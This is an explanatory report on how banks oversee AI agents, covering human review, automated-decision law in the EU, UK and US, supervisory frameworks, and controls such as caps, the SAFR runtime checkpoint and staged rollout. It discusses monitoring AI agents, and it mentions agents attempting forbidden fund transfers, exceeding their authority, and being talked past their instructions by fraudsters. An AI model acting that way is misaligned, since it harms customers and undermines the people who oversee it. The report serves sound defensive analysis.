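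A bank should be wary of having the agent write its own justification, since a language model can make a wrong payment sound reasonable. It would be safer to show the reviewer facts they can check, such as the policy clause, the earlier steps and whether anyone can undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stating in every request whether the action can be undone. A clerk could then review a reversible card block quickly and spend most of the 48 seconds saved on a payment that the bank may never recover.

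### Checking afterwards and using a second system

For actions that the bank can correct cheaply, staff can check a sample afterwards instead of approving each one. If they check 30 of the day's 600 refunds and a faulty update has made 10% of refunds wrong, they have a 96% chance of finding at least one bad refund. If only 0.5% are wrong, the chance is 14%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting a sudden fault but slow to reveal rare errors. It also comes too late for a customer whose £8,000 has gone to a thief. Hsu and colleagues list sampling among the controls a bank can use, but they give no figures on how well it works.

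A second AI system can check every action before it takes effect and doesn't get tired, but it can still miss things. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by their consequences, so that software could block a whole category. The software would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it was supposed to block. Hossain and colleagues had better results with monitoring software that records what an agent does instead of relying on the agent's account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software could block actions, the share of one agent's attempts that ended in a forbidden effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed only slightly less legitimate work.

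Adding a human reviewer to such a checker may help less than their separate catch rates would imply, because the errors that the checker misses are probably the subtle ones, which the reviewer may also miss. If the checker catches 80% of errors, 6% get through when the reviewer catches 70% of the rest, but 14% get through when the reviewer catches only 30%. The figure will be higher still if the reviewer assumes that the checker has already found anything serious.

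## What does the law require of automated decisions about customers?

Under the main laws on automated decisions in the European Union, Britain and the United States, a bank's duties depend on whether a person took a real part in the decision, what the decision was about and how it affected the customer. A loan refusal triggers several of these duties almost anywhere, while a £35 refund triggers very few, even if no employee sees it. The laws set no maximum level of autonomy for a bank's AI system. The rules are changing quickly, and some of the most detailed ones, including the main duties in the EU's AI Act, had not taken effect by December 2026.

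### Decisions made without a person

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

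Article 22 can still apply to a decision when an employee is involved. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The authorities treat a decision as automated if staff routinely apply whatever the software produces, as when a bank officer approves 500 refusals a day without considering them.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms and called the rest a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost everyone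 whose score is too low. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency denied making a decision.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score presumably relies on it strongly enough, but one that refuses 60 might not. The case concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank whose officers nearly always follow its own model.

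In a second case, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused somebody a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a firm might explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

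Suppose a bank lends to applicants who score at least 600, and one applicant scores 570. If the model adds 5 points for every €100 of monthly income left after bills, the bank can tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had another €600 left each month. If the bank had underestimated that amount by €700, the applicant could then spot the mistake.

Explaining a refusal is harder if a language model judged the application. The model can write a fluent reason for the refusal, but that reason may not be what caused it. The bank could change one fact at a time and rerun the application, but it would have to run each version several times because the model might give different answers to the same application.

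In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The EU's AI amendments of July 2026 did not make that change.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. It generally needs only a lawful reason to use the data. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or trade union membership, which a bank may see in an applicant's transactions. The Act defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful.

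According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), British customers can generally expect a firm to tell them that it automates decisions. They can also make their case, contest a decision and ask for a person to review it.

California's new regulations apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending. A human reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. From 1 January 2027, firms must notify people before using such technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal financial privacy law, so these rules may not cover most ordinary bank loans.

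### Decisions about credit and insurance

The duties in the AI Act depend on an AI system's purpose. A system is high-risk if it is meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. A model that advises a loan officer is therefore in the same class as one that refuses applicants on its own.

The developer of a high-risk system, including a bank that builds its own, must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system and keep logs. It must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. A bank that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

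These rules do not require a person to approve every loan, so a bank could probably comply through supervision by exception if its staff were really able to intervene. But knowing about a system's bias does not guarantee that overseers will resist it. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals who had been warned about a biased system still adopted some of its bias.

The Act's entry on credit excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Banks give software more autonomy in fraud detection than almost anywhere else, and the exception is sensible for a card payment that the bank must approve or decline within milliseconds. The exception is harder to justify for an account that stays frozen for weeks. Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply to the freeze, because losing access to wages is a significant effect.

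The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and insurance systems. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and appointing national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market by the new date must comply only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

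A bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. This gives banks a reason not to improve old models, which can fail when conditions change, as Khoei found with car loans during the pandemic. The regulation refers to a significant change in a system's "design", and it is unclear whether refitting the same model to new data would count.

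The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may matter sooner, since member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can afford a loan, the consumer can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the assessment and the decision. The directive covers assessments that merely involve automation, so a bank can't avoid these duties by having an officer make the final decision.

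Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as whether to lend or insure. The technology's output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor, but it need not be the only factor. For example, the law applies if a loan officer refuses a loan partly because of a risk score.

The lender must tell people that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must also describe in plain language what part the technology played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. This is a much better definition of review than one that only requires a person to click "approve". However, the lender has to provide this review only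 "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law's list of definitions doesn't explain that phrase.

Colorado's law excludes fraud prevention, routine customer service and tools that only organise information for a person to read. It also excludes chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, provided that nobody intends them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the law makes specific accommodations for creditors and insurers. For example, a lender can use the refusal notice that federal law already requires if the notice also contains what Colorado asks for.

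The duties start on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has until then to write detailed rules, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law and, until 2030, must give firms 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking action. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI could delay the start.

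### Duties that depend on the result

Other laws apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

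This indirectly limits which models a lender can use, because a lender that can't identify the reasons for a model's refusal can't comply. But the required explanation is less detailed than the one the Court of Justice suggested. An American lender can say that income was insufficient for the amount requested without saying how much more would have been enough. The applicant in the earlier example would learn that their income was too low, but not that it was €600 a month short.

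British financial regulation is broader. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, a firm must work towards good outcomes for its retail customers, whether they want a fee refund or a loan. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. Freshfields points out that senior managers remain responsible for AI risks in their part of the business, even if the firm neither develops nor licenses the AI. A parliamentary committee has asked the FCA for practical guidance on what this means, including how much assurance a manager needs before relying on an AI system.

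The FCA's approach leaves fewer gaps, but it makes compliance harder to judge in advance. A bank can more easily check whether it sent a refusal notice within 30 days than whether an assistant that wrongly refuses one refund in 50 is delivering good outcomes.

### What American supervisors expect of AI agents

Banks also answer to supervisors, whose guidance can influence them without being law. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) covers statistical models but excludes simple rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

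SR 26-2 can therefore cover only part of the process for a loan application. If an agent collects the documents, a statistical model calculates the risk and a fixed rule checks the applicant's income, the guidance covers only the statistical model. But an agent that copies the wrong income into the application can cause a wrong refusal even if the model works perfectly.

The exclusion matters less than it might seem. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. Supervisors can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* therefore calls the exclusion "not a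 reprieve".

Banks still had little idea what a supervisor would want to see from an AI agent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which issued the same guidance to national banks, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI. In June regulators were asking banks how they used AI but were not yet prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

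On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework called *Super Intelligence*. The name follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence, and the framework covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. It suggests classifying each use more by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how much human oversight there is than by the system's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

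Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may consider reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and which systems the agent can reach. Under the framework, "human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. A clerk who learns of a wrong transfer the next morning would not meet that definition. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks and mostly describes what a bank "may" do.

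FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, gave brokers similar advice about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended to give them, or take so many steps that a firm can't reconstruct what happened. It suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access to systems, deciding where a person must be involved, recording agents' actions, and restricting what they can do. The report added no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a broker uses.

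State officials want more oversight of AI in finance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining banks' AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are urging Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies that left AI agents out of their guidance.

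### The loan refusal and the £35 refund

The table applies the main rules to two of the five requests, supposing that the customer lives where each rule applies.

| Rule | What triggers it | Loan refusal | Refusal of a £35 refund | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, if software decides | Probably not | In force |
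| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes, if software decides | Probably not | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI that evaluates creditworthiness | Yes, even if an officer decides | No | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Yes, even if an officer decides | Probably not | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
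| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit | Yes, whoever decides | No | In force |
| UK Consumer Duty | A firm's treatment of retail customers | Yes, whoever decides | Yes, whoever decides | In force |

If a bank in the EU lets a model refuse loans on its own, it must qualify for one of Article 22's exceptions and offer human intervention. If an officer genuinely reconsiders each case, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. If the officer follows the model almost every time, the bank should assume Article 22 applies, because the review isn't meaningful and because of the SCHUFA ruling. The AI Act's duties will be the same in all three cases.

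A right to human review after the decision costs a bank much less than having staff approve every refusal, but it corrects fewer mistakes. Suppose a bank would refuse 1,000 applicants without human review, 30 of them wrongly. Having staff review every case before the decision, at £10 each, would cost £10,000 and prevent 21 wrong refusals if they caught 70% of the errors. If the bank instead reviewed refusals only on request, and one applicant in 20 asked, it would spend £500. But if people with a good case were no more likely to ask than the others, reviewers would see only one or two of the 30 wrong refusals. The explanation that comes with a refusal is therefore important, because it helps people with a good case decide to ask for a review.

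The refund is different mainly because losing £35 is unlikely to count as a significant effect. The amount alone may not decide this, since the Austrian case concerned a contract for €10 a month. But that customer could not get the contract at all, whereas a customer who is denied a refund keeps the account and loses a small sum once. A customer whose rent payment failed because of the missing £35 would have a stronger argument.

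Rules that depend on the effect on one person may not cover a small harm repeated many times. If an assistant misreads the bank's policy and wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds, customers lose £350,000 in total, but possibly none of them has suffered a significant effect. In Britain the Consumer Duty still applies, and each customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. As with false answers, though, many will never learn that the assistant was wrong.

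### Does the law need a scale of autonomy?

Hsu and colleagues argue that SR 26-2 has made it even harder for American supervisors to compare banks' agents. They say no published standard specifies how a firm should state what its agent may do, how autonomously it may act, and within what controls. They fear that if an agent causes serious harm at a bank before such a standard exists, regulators will respond with crude rules that also hold back useful agents.

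The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but its high-risk listing for credit doesn't distinguish between those levels. The Act also doesn't list sending payments as high-risk. An assistant that can send £8,000 to a new payee may be able to do more damage in a minute than a scoring model that advises an officer, yet only the scoring model is high-risk under the Act. Payment law governs who bears the loss, but it doesn't set how much freedom the assistant may have.

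Defenders of the present approach can reply that duties based on outcomes apply at every level of autonomy. An American lender must give the same reasons for a refusal whether an officer or a model made the decision. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake even though the chatbot had only answered a question. Such duties also don't need rewriting each time the technology changes, whereas lawmakers who based a law on an autonomy scale would have to choose among scales that rate the same assistant differently.

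A legal scale would also encourage evasion. If the law were stricter for agents that act alone than for agents that need approval, a bank could avoid the stricter rules by hiring a clerk to approve everything. Article 22 already has this problem because it in effect has two levels, automated and not automated. Courts and data protection authorities have had to check whether human involvement is more than nominal to stop firms from exploiting it. Colorado's test is harder to evade because adding a person isn't enough to avoid it.

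Outcome-based duties depend on somebody noticing the outcome, and wrongly refused applicants may not. These duties also apply late, since a bank may have given an AI agent too much freedom for months before anyone suffers a loss.

A legal scale of AI autonomy would probably add little in lending, where the type of decision already triggers detailed duties. The case for a scale is stronger where agents move money or change records, because the rules on automated decisions barely cover those actions. Even there, the scale would have to combine the level of autonomy with the consequences of an error, as the OCC's framework and Singapore's proposed guidance for financial firms do. Neither specifies how much a particular agent may do alone, so banks have to set most of those limits themselves.

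## How do banks limit what their AI may decide?

Banks can limit an AI system much as they limit a junior employee, by giving it access to few systems and capping what it may approve on its own. Software enforces these limits far more reliably than instructions to the model do, but only where the bank can state the limit as a precise rule. Singapore's financial regulator has published detailed guidance on setting such limits, but there is much less public evidence on how well they work.

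Suppose a British bank wants its assistant to refund overdraft fees without asking staff, and customers make 600 refund requests a day. Before choosing any limit, the bank has to decide how much this use of AI matters.

### Rating a use of AI

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) sets out good practices that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, observed in a review of selected banks. According to Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, these include keeping an inventory of the bank's AI systems, with the approved purpose of each, and rating what financial firms call the risk materiality of each use on three dimensions. The dimensions are the impact on customers, the bank and others; the complexity of the model or system; and the bank's reliance on the AI, which takes into account how much autonomy the bank has given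 it and how involved people are.

With invented ratings, three uses might compare as follows.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund overdraft fees of up to £50 | Low, because each error costs little | Medium, because a language model chooses among several tools | High, because no person approves the refund |
| Prepare £8,000 payments for a clerk to release | High, because the bank may never recover the money | Medium, because a language model interprets the request | Medium, because the clerk may overlook errors |
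| Score loan applications for an officer | High, because a refusal can seriously harm the applicant | Low, if a simple statistical formula produces the score | Medium, or high if officers nearly always follow the score |

Autonomy affects only the reliance rating, so a use can matter a great deal even if a person approves every action. Reliance is also the easiest dimension to get wrong, because if adding a reviewer lowers the rating, a reviewer who approves everything by reflex lowers it too. A bank should therefore base this rating on how many errors its reviewers catch.

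In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines that use the same three dimensions, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026) describes two ratings in the proposal: an inherent rating before controls and a residual rating after them. Preparing £8,000 payments might have a high inherent rating but only a medium residual one, because a clerk releases each payment. If the bank removed the clerk, the residual rating should rise. Higher ratings also mean stricter controls under the proposal, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025).

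MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet some of the expectations and another year to meet the rest (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, including AI from third parties (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*). MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

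MindForge, a consortium of MAS and financial firms, has published more practical advice. Linklaters' *Singapore* describes MindForge's handbook for executives as a companion to the guidelines. According to Rajah & Tann, a related tool lists specific controls, and two case studies illustrate them. One covers extracting information from documents and summarising them, and the other covers writing code. An employee can check a summary or a piece of code before anyone uses it, so neither case helps a bank much in deciding what refunds an assistant may give on its own.

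### Giving an agent an employee's limits

Banks already decide how much each employee may approve. A clerk might approve refunds of up to £50 and a team leader up to £200, while a manager handles larger ones. A bank could give its AI assistant the same limit as a clerk.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, drew a similar comparison in November 2026, between AI agents and the outside investment managers that family offices hire. A family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth, lets its manager trade freely within an agreed mandate, without approving every trade. Menon asked why anyone would grant an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). His comparison supports strict limits, but also some autonomy within them.

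An AI agent with the same refund limit as a clerk can still do far more damage, because it works much faster. With a £50 limit, a clerk who handles 60 requests a day can wrongly refund at most £3,000 a day. Software that paid one £50 refund a second could lose £180,000 in an hour. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, The Business Times, 2026).

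A bank therefore needs to limit how often an agent acts as well as how much it can spend each time. If each refund is worth at most *v*, the agent can make at most *r* refunds an hour, and staff take *t* hours to notice a fault and stop it, the largest possible loss is

*v* × *r* × *t*

With caps of £50 per refund and 150 refunds an hour, a fault that lasts 40 minutes costs at most £5,000. At one refund a second, the same fault could cost £120,000. The same calculation helps explain why caps are not enough for large payments. Even with caps of £10,000 per payment and 30 payments an hour, the bank could lose £200,000 in 40 minutes.

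Clerks also differ from AI agents in that a bank can dismiss them for carelessness or dishonesty, and the threat of dismissal deters both. A cap doesn't address this difference.

### How software limits an agent

Hsu and colleagues list 55 controls, from restricted logins to approval steps, and argue that no layer of controls is enough on its own. The table shows how some common controls might apply to the refund assistant.

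| Limit | How the bank might use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can read the customer's account but cannot edit their address | A leak of something the assistant has read |
| List of allowed actions | It can look up a fee, refund it and write to the customer | A refund for the wrong reason |
| List of forbidden actions | It cannot pay a new payee or change a credit limit | A harmful action that nobody listed |
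| Caps on value and frequency | It can refund up to £50, once per customer every 90 days, and 150 times an hour | Wrong refunds below the caps |
| Approval step | A clerk must release any larger refund | An error that the clerk overlooks |
| Log | Software records every action and the rule that allowed it | Nothing, if it is complete, but it cannot prevent harm |
| Way to stop the agent | Staff can suspend all refunds at once | Refunds that customers have already received |

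A list of forbidden actions is useful even when software blocks everything that is not on the list of allowed ones, because it gives the bank specific failures to test for. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering. It may read cases, look up transactions, draft a report and recommend an outcome, but it may not close a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or report anything to a regulator. A tester can try to make the agent take each forbidden action.

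Caps need careful design because people can work around them. A customer who wants £150 could ask for £50 three times, so the bank needs a cap per customer as well as per refund. A cap can also delay refunds to honest customers. If an error at the bank charges 5,000 people a fee they don't owe, an assistant limited to 150 refunds an hour will take over 33 hours to repay them. When the assistant reaches its cap, it would be better for the software to alert staff, who can check the cause and raise the cap, than to refuse every further request.

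The bank could instead tell the model never to refund more than £50. The model would receive this instruction as text, along with the customer's messages and anything else it reads, and all of that text would influence what it does. Suppose 50 of the day's 600 requests are for more than £50, and the model obeys the instruction 99.9% of the time. It would still make about 18 forbidden refunds a year. Fraudsters could raise that number considerably by finding wording that makes the model disobey and using it repeatedly.

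A software limit works outside the model. The refund tool rejects any request above £50, however persuasive the customer was. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* describes the aim as making forbidden actions "structurally unavailable rather than merely prohibited".

Software limits can only test what the bank has defined. A program can check whether a refund is below £50, but it can't check whether a customer "deserves" one unless the bank turns that into rules about fees, dates and past refunds. Instructions to the model remain useful for judgements that software can't check, such as when to apologise or how to explain a refusal.

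### Checking each action before it happens

Singapore has also produced a design for checking agents' actions at runtime, meaning while the agents are in use. On 3 July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision to act and the action itself. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes how it works.

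The process begins with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. The checkpoint then confirms the agent's identity by comparing it with a register of the bank's agents. If the agent is on the register, the software retrieves the relevant rules from a rulebook, which can include the bank's policies, legal requirements, the terms of a product and limits set by the customer. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

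- deny, which blocks the action
- escalate, which sends it to a person
- execute, which lets it go ahead automatically
- observe, which lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring

Finally, an audit log records the decision. The system can add entries to the log but not change old ones, and any tampering leaves a trace.

The next table shows how the checkpoint handles two of the five requests. The bank's rules are invented, and £1,600 is roughly the amount above which approval was worth its cost in the earlier illustration.

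| Step | Refund a £35 fee | Send £8,000 to a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the proposed action | Refund £35, because this is the customer's first overdraft fee this year | Send £8,000, because the customer asked for it and confirmed the details |
| Agent identity | The register lists the assistant for refunds | The register lists the assistant for preparing payments |
| Rulebook | Allow up to £50, once every 90 days | A clerk must release any payment above £1,600 to a new payee |
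| Outcome | Execute | Escalate |
| Audit log | Records the refund and the rule that allowed it | Records the request, the rule and later the clerk's decision |

Small changes to the case would produce different outcomes. If the customer had received a refund last month, the software would escalate the request. If the assistant tried to pay the £35 into someone else's account, the software would deny the request. If the bank had paid twice as many refunds as usual that day, the software might select "observe", so the customer would get the money while staff looked for a fault.

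The checkpoint can still approve a mistake if the assistant gives it wrong information. For example, the assistant might misread the account and report a customer's fifth overdraft fee as the first. The checkpoint would then approve the refund unless it looked up the number of fees itself. The bank should therefore take as many facts as possible from its own records rather than from the assistant.

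A fraudulent payment is harder to catch when the fraudster has persuaded the customer to send it, because the agent's identity, the amount and the customer's confirmation are all genuine. The rule about new payees sends the £8,000 payment to a clerk, but a £1,500 payment to the same fraudster would go through.

A bank can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. Developers can build an agent to produce the record before each action, or they can put a gateway between an existing agent and the bank's other systems to intercept its requests. The first approach should give the checkpoint better information about the agent's reasons. A gateway depends less on the agent's cooperation, but it may receive only the amount and the payee, and it may miss actions an agent takes by clicking through a screen instead of sending requests to other software.

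Charltons Quantum compares the checkpoint to the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second employee must approve an action, except that here code gives the approval. However, a second employee can sometimes notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a customer who seems frightened. SAFR keeps some of this benefit if its rules escalate the right cases to a person.

Banks do not have to use SAFR, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a prediction of future guidance (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Charltons Quantum still expects supervisors to start asking about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape what MAS expects of firms. MAS's planned consultation on agents gives some support to that forecast, as does the national AI mission on safe agentic transactions that its chairman announced in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (Gan, 2026).

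### An agent that handles problem payments

Hsu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how a bank's rating, limits and checks might work together. A bank buys an agent to handle payment exceptions, which are payments its usual automatic process cannot complete, perhaps because the name and account number don't match. The vendor's tests show that the agent handles them reliably.

The bank decides that the agent must not move money by itself and that a person must approve any message to a customer. The agent's actual limits, at tier T2, are stricter. It can update internal records but may not move funds or contact anyone outside the bank at all. The bank then tests whether these limits hold in its own systems.

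The agent's login credential refers to its approved limits, so the payments platform can confirm which agent is calling and what it may do. When the agent tries to move funds, which its limits don't allow, software blocks and logs the attempt. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends its approval of the agent until the bank has repeated the tests, and the committee that oversees AI sees the suspension the same day.

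An AI agent's blocked attempt does no harm, but the bank should still find out why it happened. One attempt in a month may be a random error, while 40 in an hour suggest an attack or a faulty update. If nobody reads the log of blocked attempts, the bank could miss a change in the agent's behavior.

Even the actions an agent is allowed to take carry some risk. For example, an agent correcting a payment might enter the wrong account number in an internal record. If an employee approves the correction, the money goes to the wrong person, even though the agent did not send it. This can happen when the software enforces every limit correctly, so the bank relies on the employee to notice the wrong number.

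### What banks have disclosed

The bank BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", according to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*. Each can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). The login lets the bank give each digital employee its own access rights, as it would a person.

HR Grapevine (2025) reports that BNY restricts each copy of a digital employee to one team so that none has broad access to the company's information. One digital employee can find a flaw in the bank's code, then write and submit a correction on its own, but a manager has to approve it. Others check payment instructions. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* describes agents that identify problems with stuck transactions, which is much less dangerous than releasing the money.

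BNY also lets ordinary employees build agents on its internal platform, Eliza. At first they could build agents only for themselves. Certain teams and roles can now share an agent with up to ten colleagues, according to OpenAI, whose models BNY uses. This cap limits how many people a badly designed agent can affect before somebody notices.

Other banks mostly describe similar work. Hsu and colleagues report that agents at DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. Bank of Singapore does not let its agents make credit decisions. Fintech News Singapore lists the bank and its parent company, OCBC, among the firms in SAFR's case studies. Starling's assistant has more direct access to customers' money, but it arranges transfers and bills when the customer asks.

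In the SAFR case studies, AI agents have more autonomy in payments than in other work. According to Rajah & Tann, payment agents carry out routine transactions within limits the firm sets in advance. In wealth management, agents review documents and write structured assessments, and in client engagement they draft material for staff. The paper covers payment companies as well as banks, with examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and Circle.

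These accounts describe tasks and approvals more than sums of money. Banks have good reason not to publish exact caps, because a fraudster who knew that an assistant automatically refunds up to £50 would keep claims within that limit. A supervisor can examine the caps in private, but customers and researchers can't compare them.

JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo have platforms comparable to BNY's, according to Hsu and colleagues. When thousands of employees can build agents, a bank can't easily review each one before use. Hsu and colleagues propose setting limits for the whole platform. For instance, the software could prevent any agent from moving funds or acting above tier T2 without a further check. Individual agents could have stricter limits but not looser ones.

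### Widening the limits in stages

A bank can start with tight limits and loosen them as it learns how the agent performs. Hsu and colleagues' list of controls includes "shadow mode", in which an agent makes decisions that have no effect, and "canary" deployment, in which it handles only a small part of the traffic. The stages for the refund assistant might look like this.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the bank learns |
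|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decide every request, while staff make the real decisions | How often it would have been wrong |
| Human approval | Prepare refunds for a clerk to release | Whether it uses the tools correctly |
| Small trial | Refund up to £20 alone for 5% of customers | How customers and fraudsters respond |
| Full use | Refund up to £50 alone for all customers | Whether the error rate stays low at scale |

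How much evidence the bank needs depends on the error rate it will accept. If the assistant makes no mistakes in 600 shadow decisions, the bank can be 95% confident that the assistant's true error rate is below 0.5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which might be appropriate for payments, the bank would need about 3,000 decisions without a mistake. It should also have someone review the cases where the assistant and the staff disagree, because the staff may be the ones who are wrong.

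The small trial limits the damage from faults that the first two stages missed. If the bank gets 600 requests a day, a trial with 5% of customers handles about 30 of them. If a fault makes 10% of refunds wrong, the bank pays three wrong refunds a day instead of 60.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. £20 refunds may involve simpler cases than £50 refunds, and fraudsters may ignore the assistant until it can pay enough to be worth their time. A bank that raised the limit from £50 to £500 because the assistant had handled small refunds well would be relying on evidence about a different task.

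BNY widened its use of agents in a broadly similar order. According to Forrester, it built the platform and trained its staff before it started using autonomous agents in its core operations. The bank provided more than 170,000 hours of AI training. Training can help employees recognise a bad result, but it doesn't replace testing the agents.

### When a bank should tighten them again

A new model version is the clearest reason to tighten an agent's limits. The agent's behaviour may change even if its tools and instructions stay the same. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall but fail in cases that the old one handled well, so the bank can't rely on its earlier tests. A bank that rents its model must also make sure the vendor tells it when the model changes.

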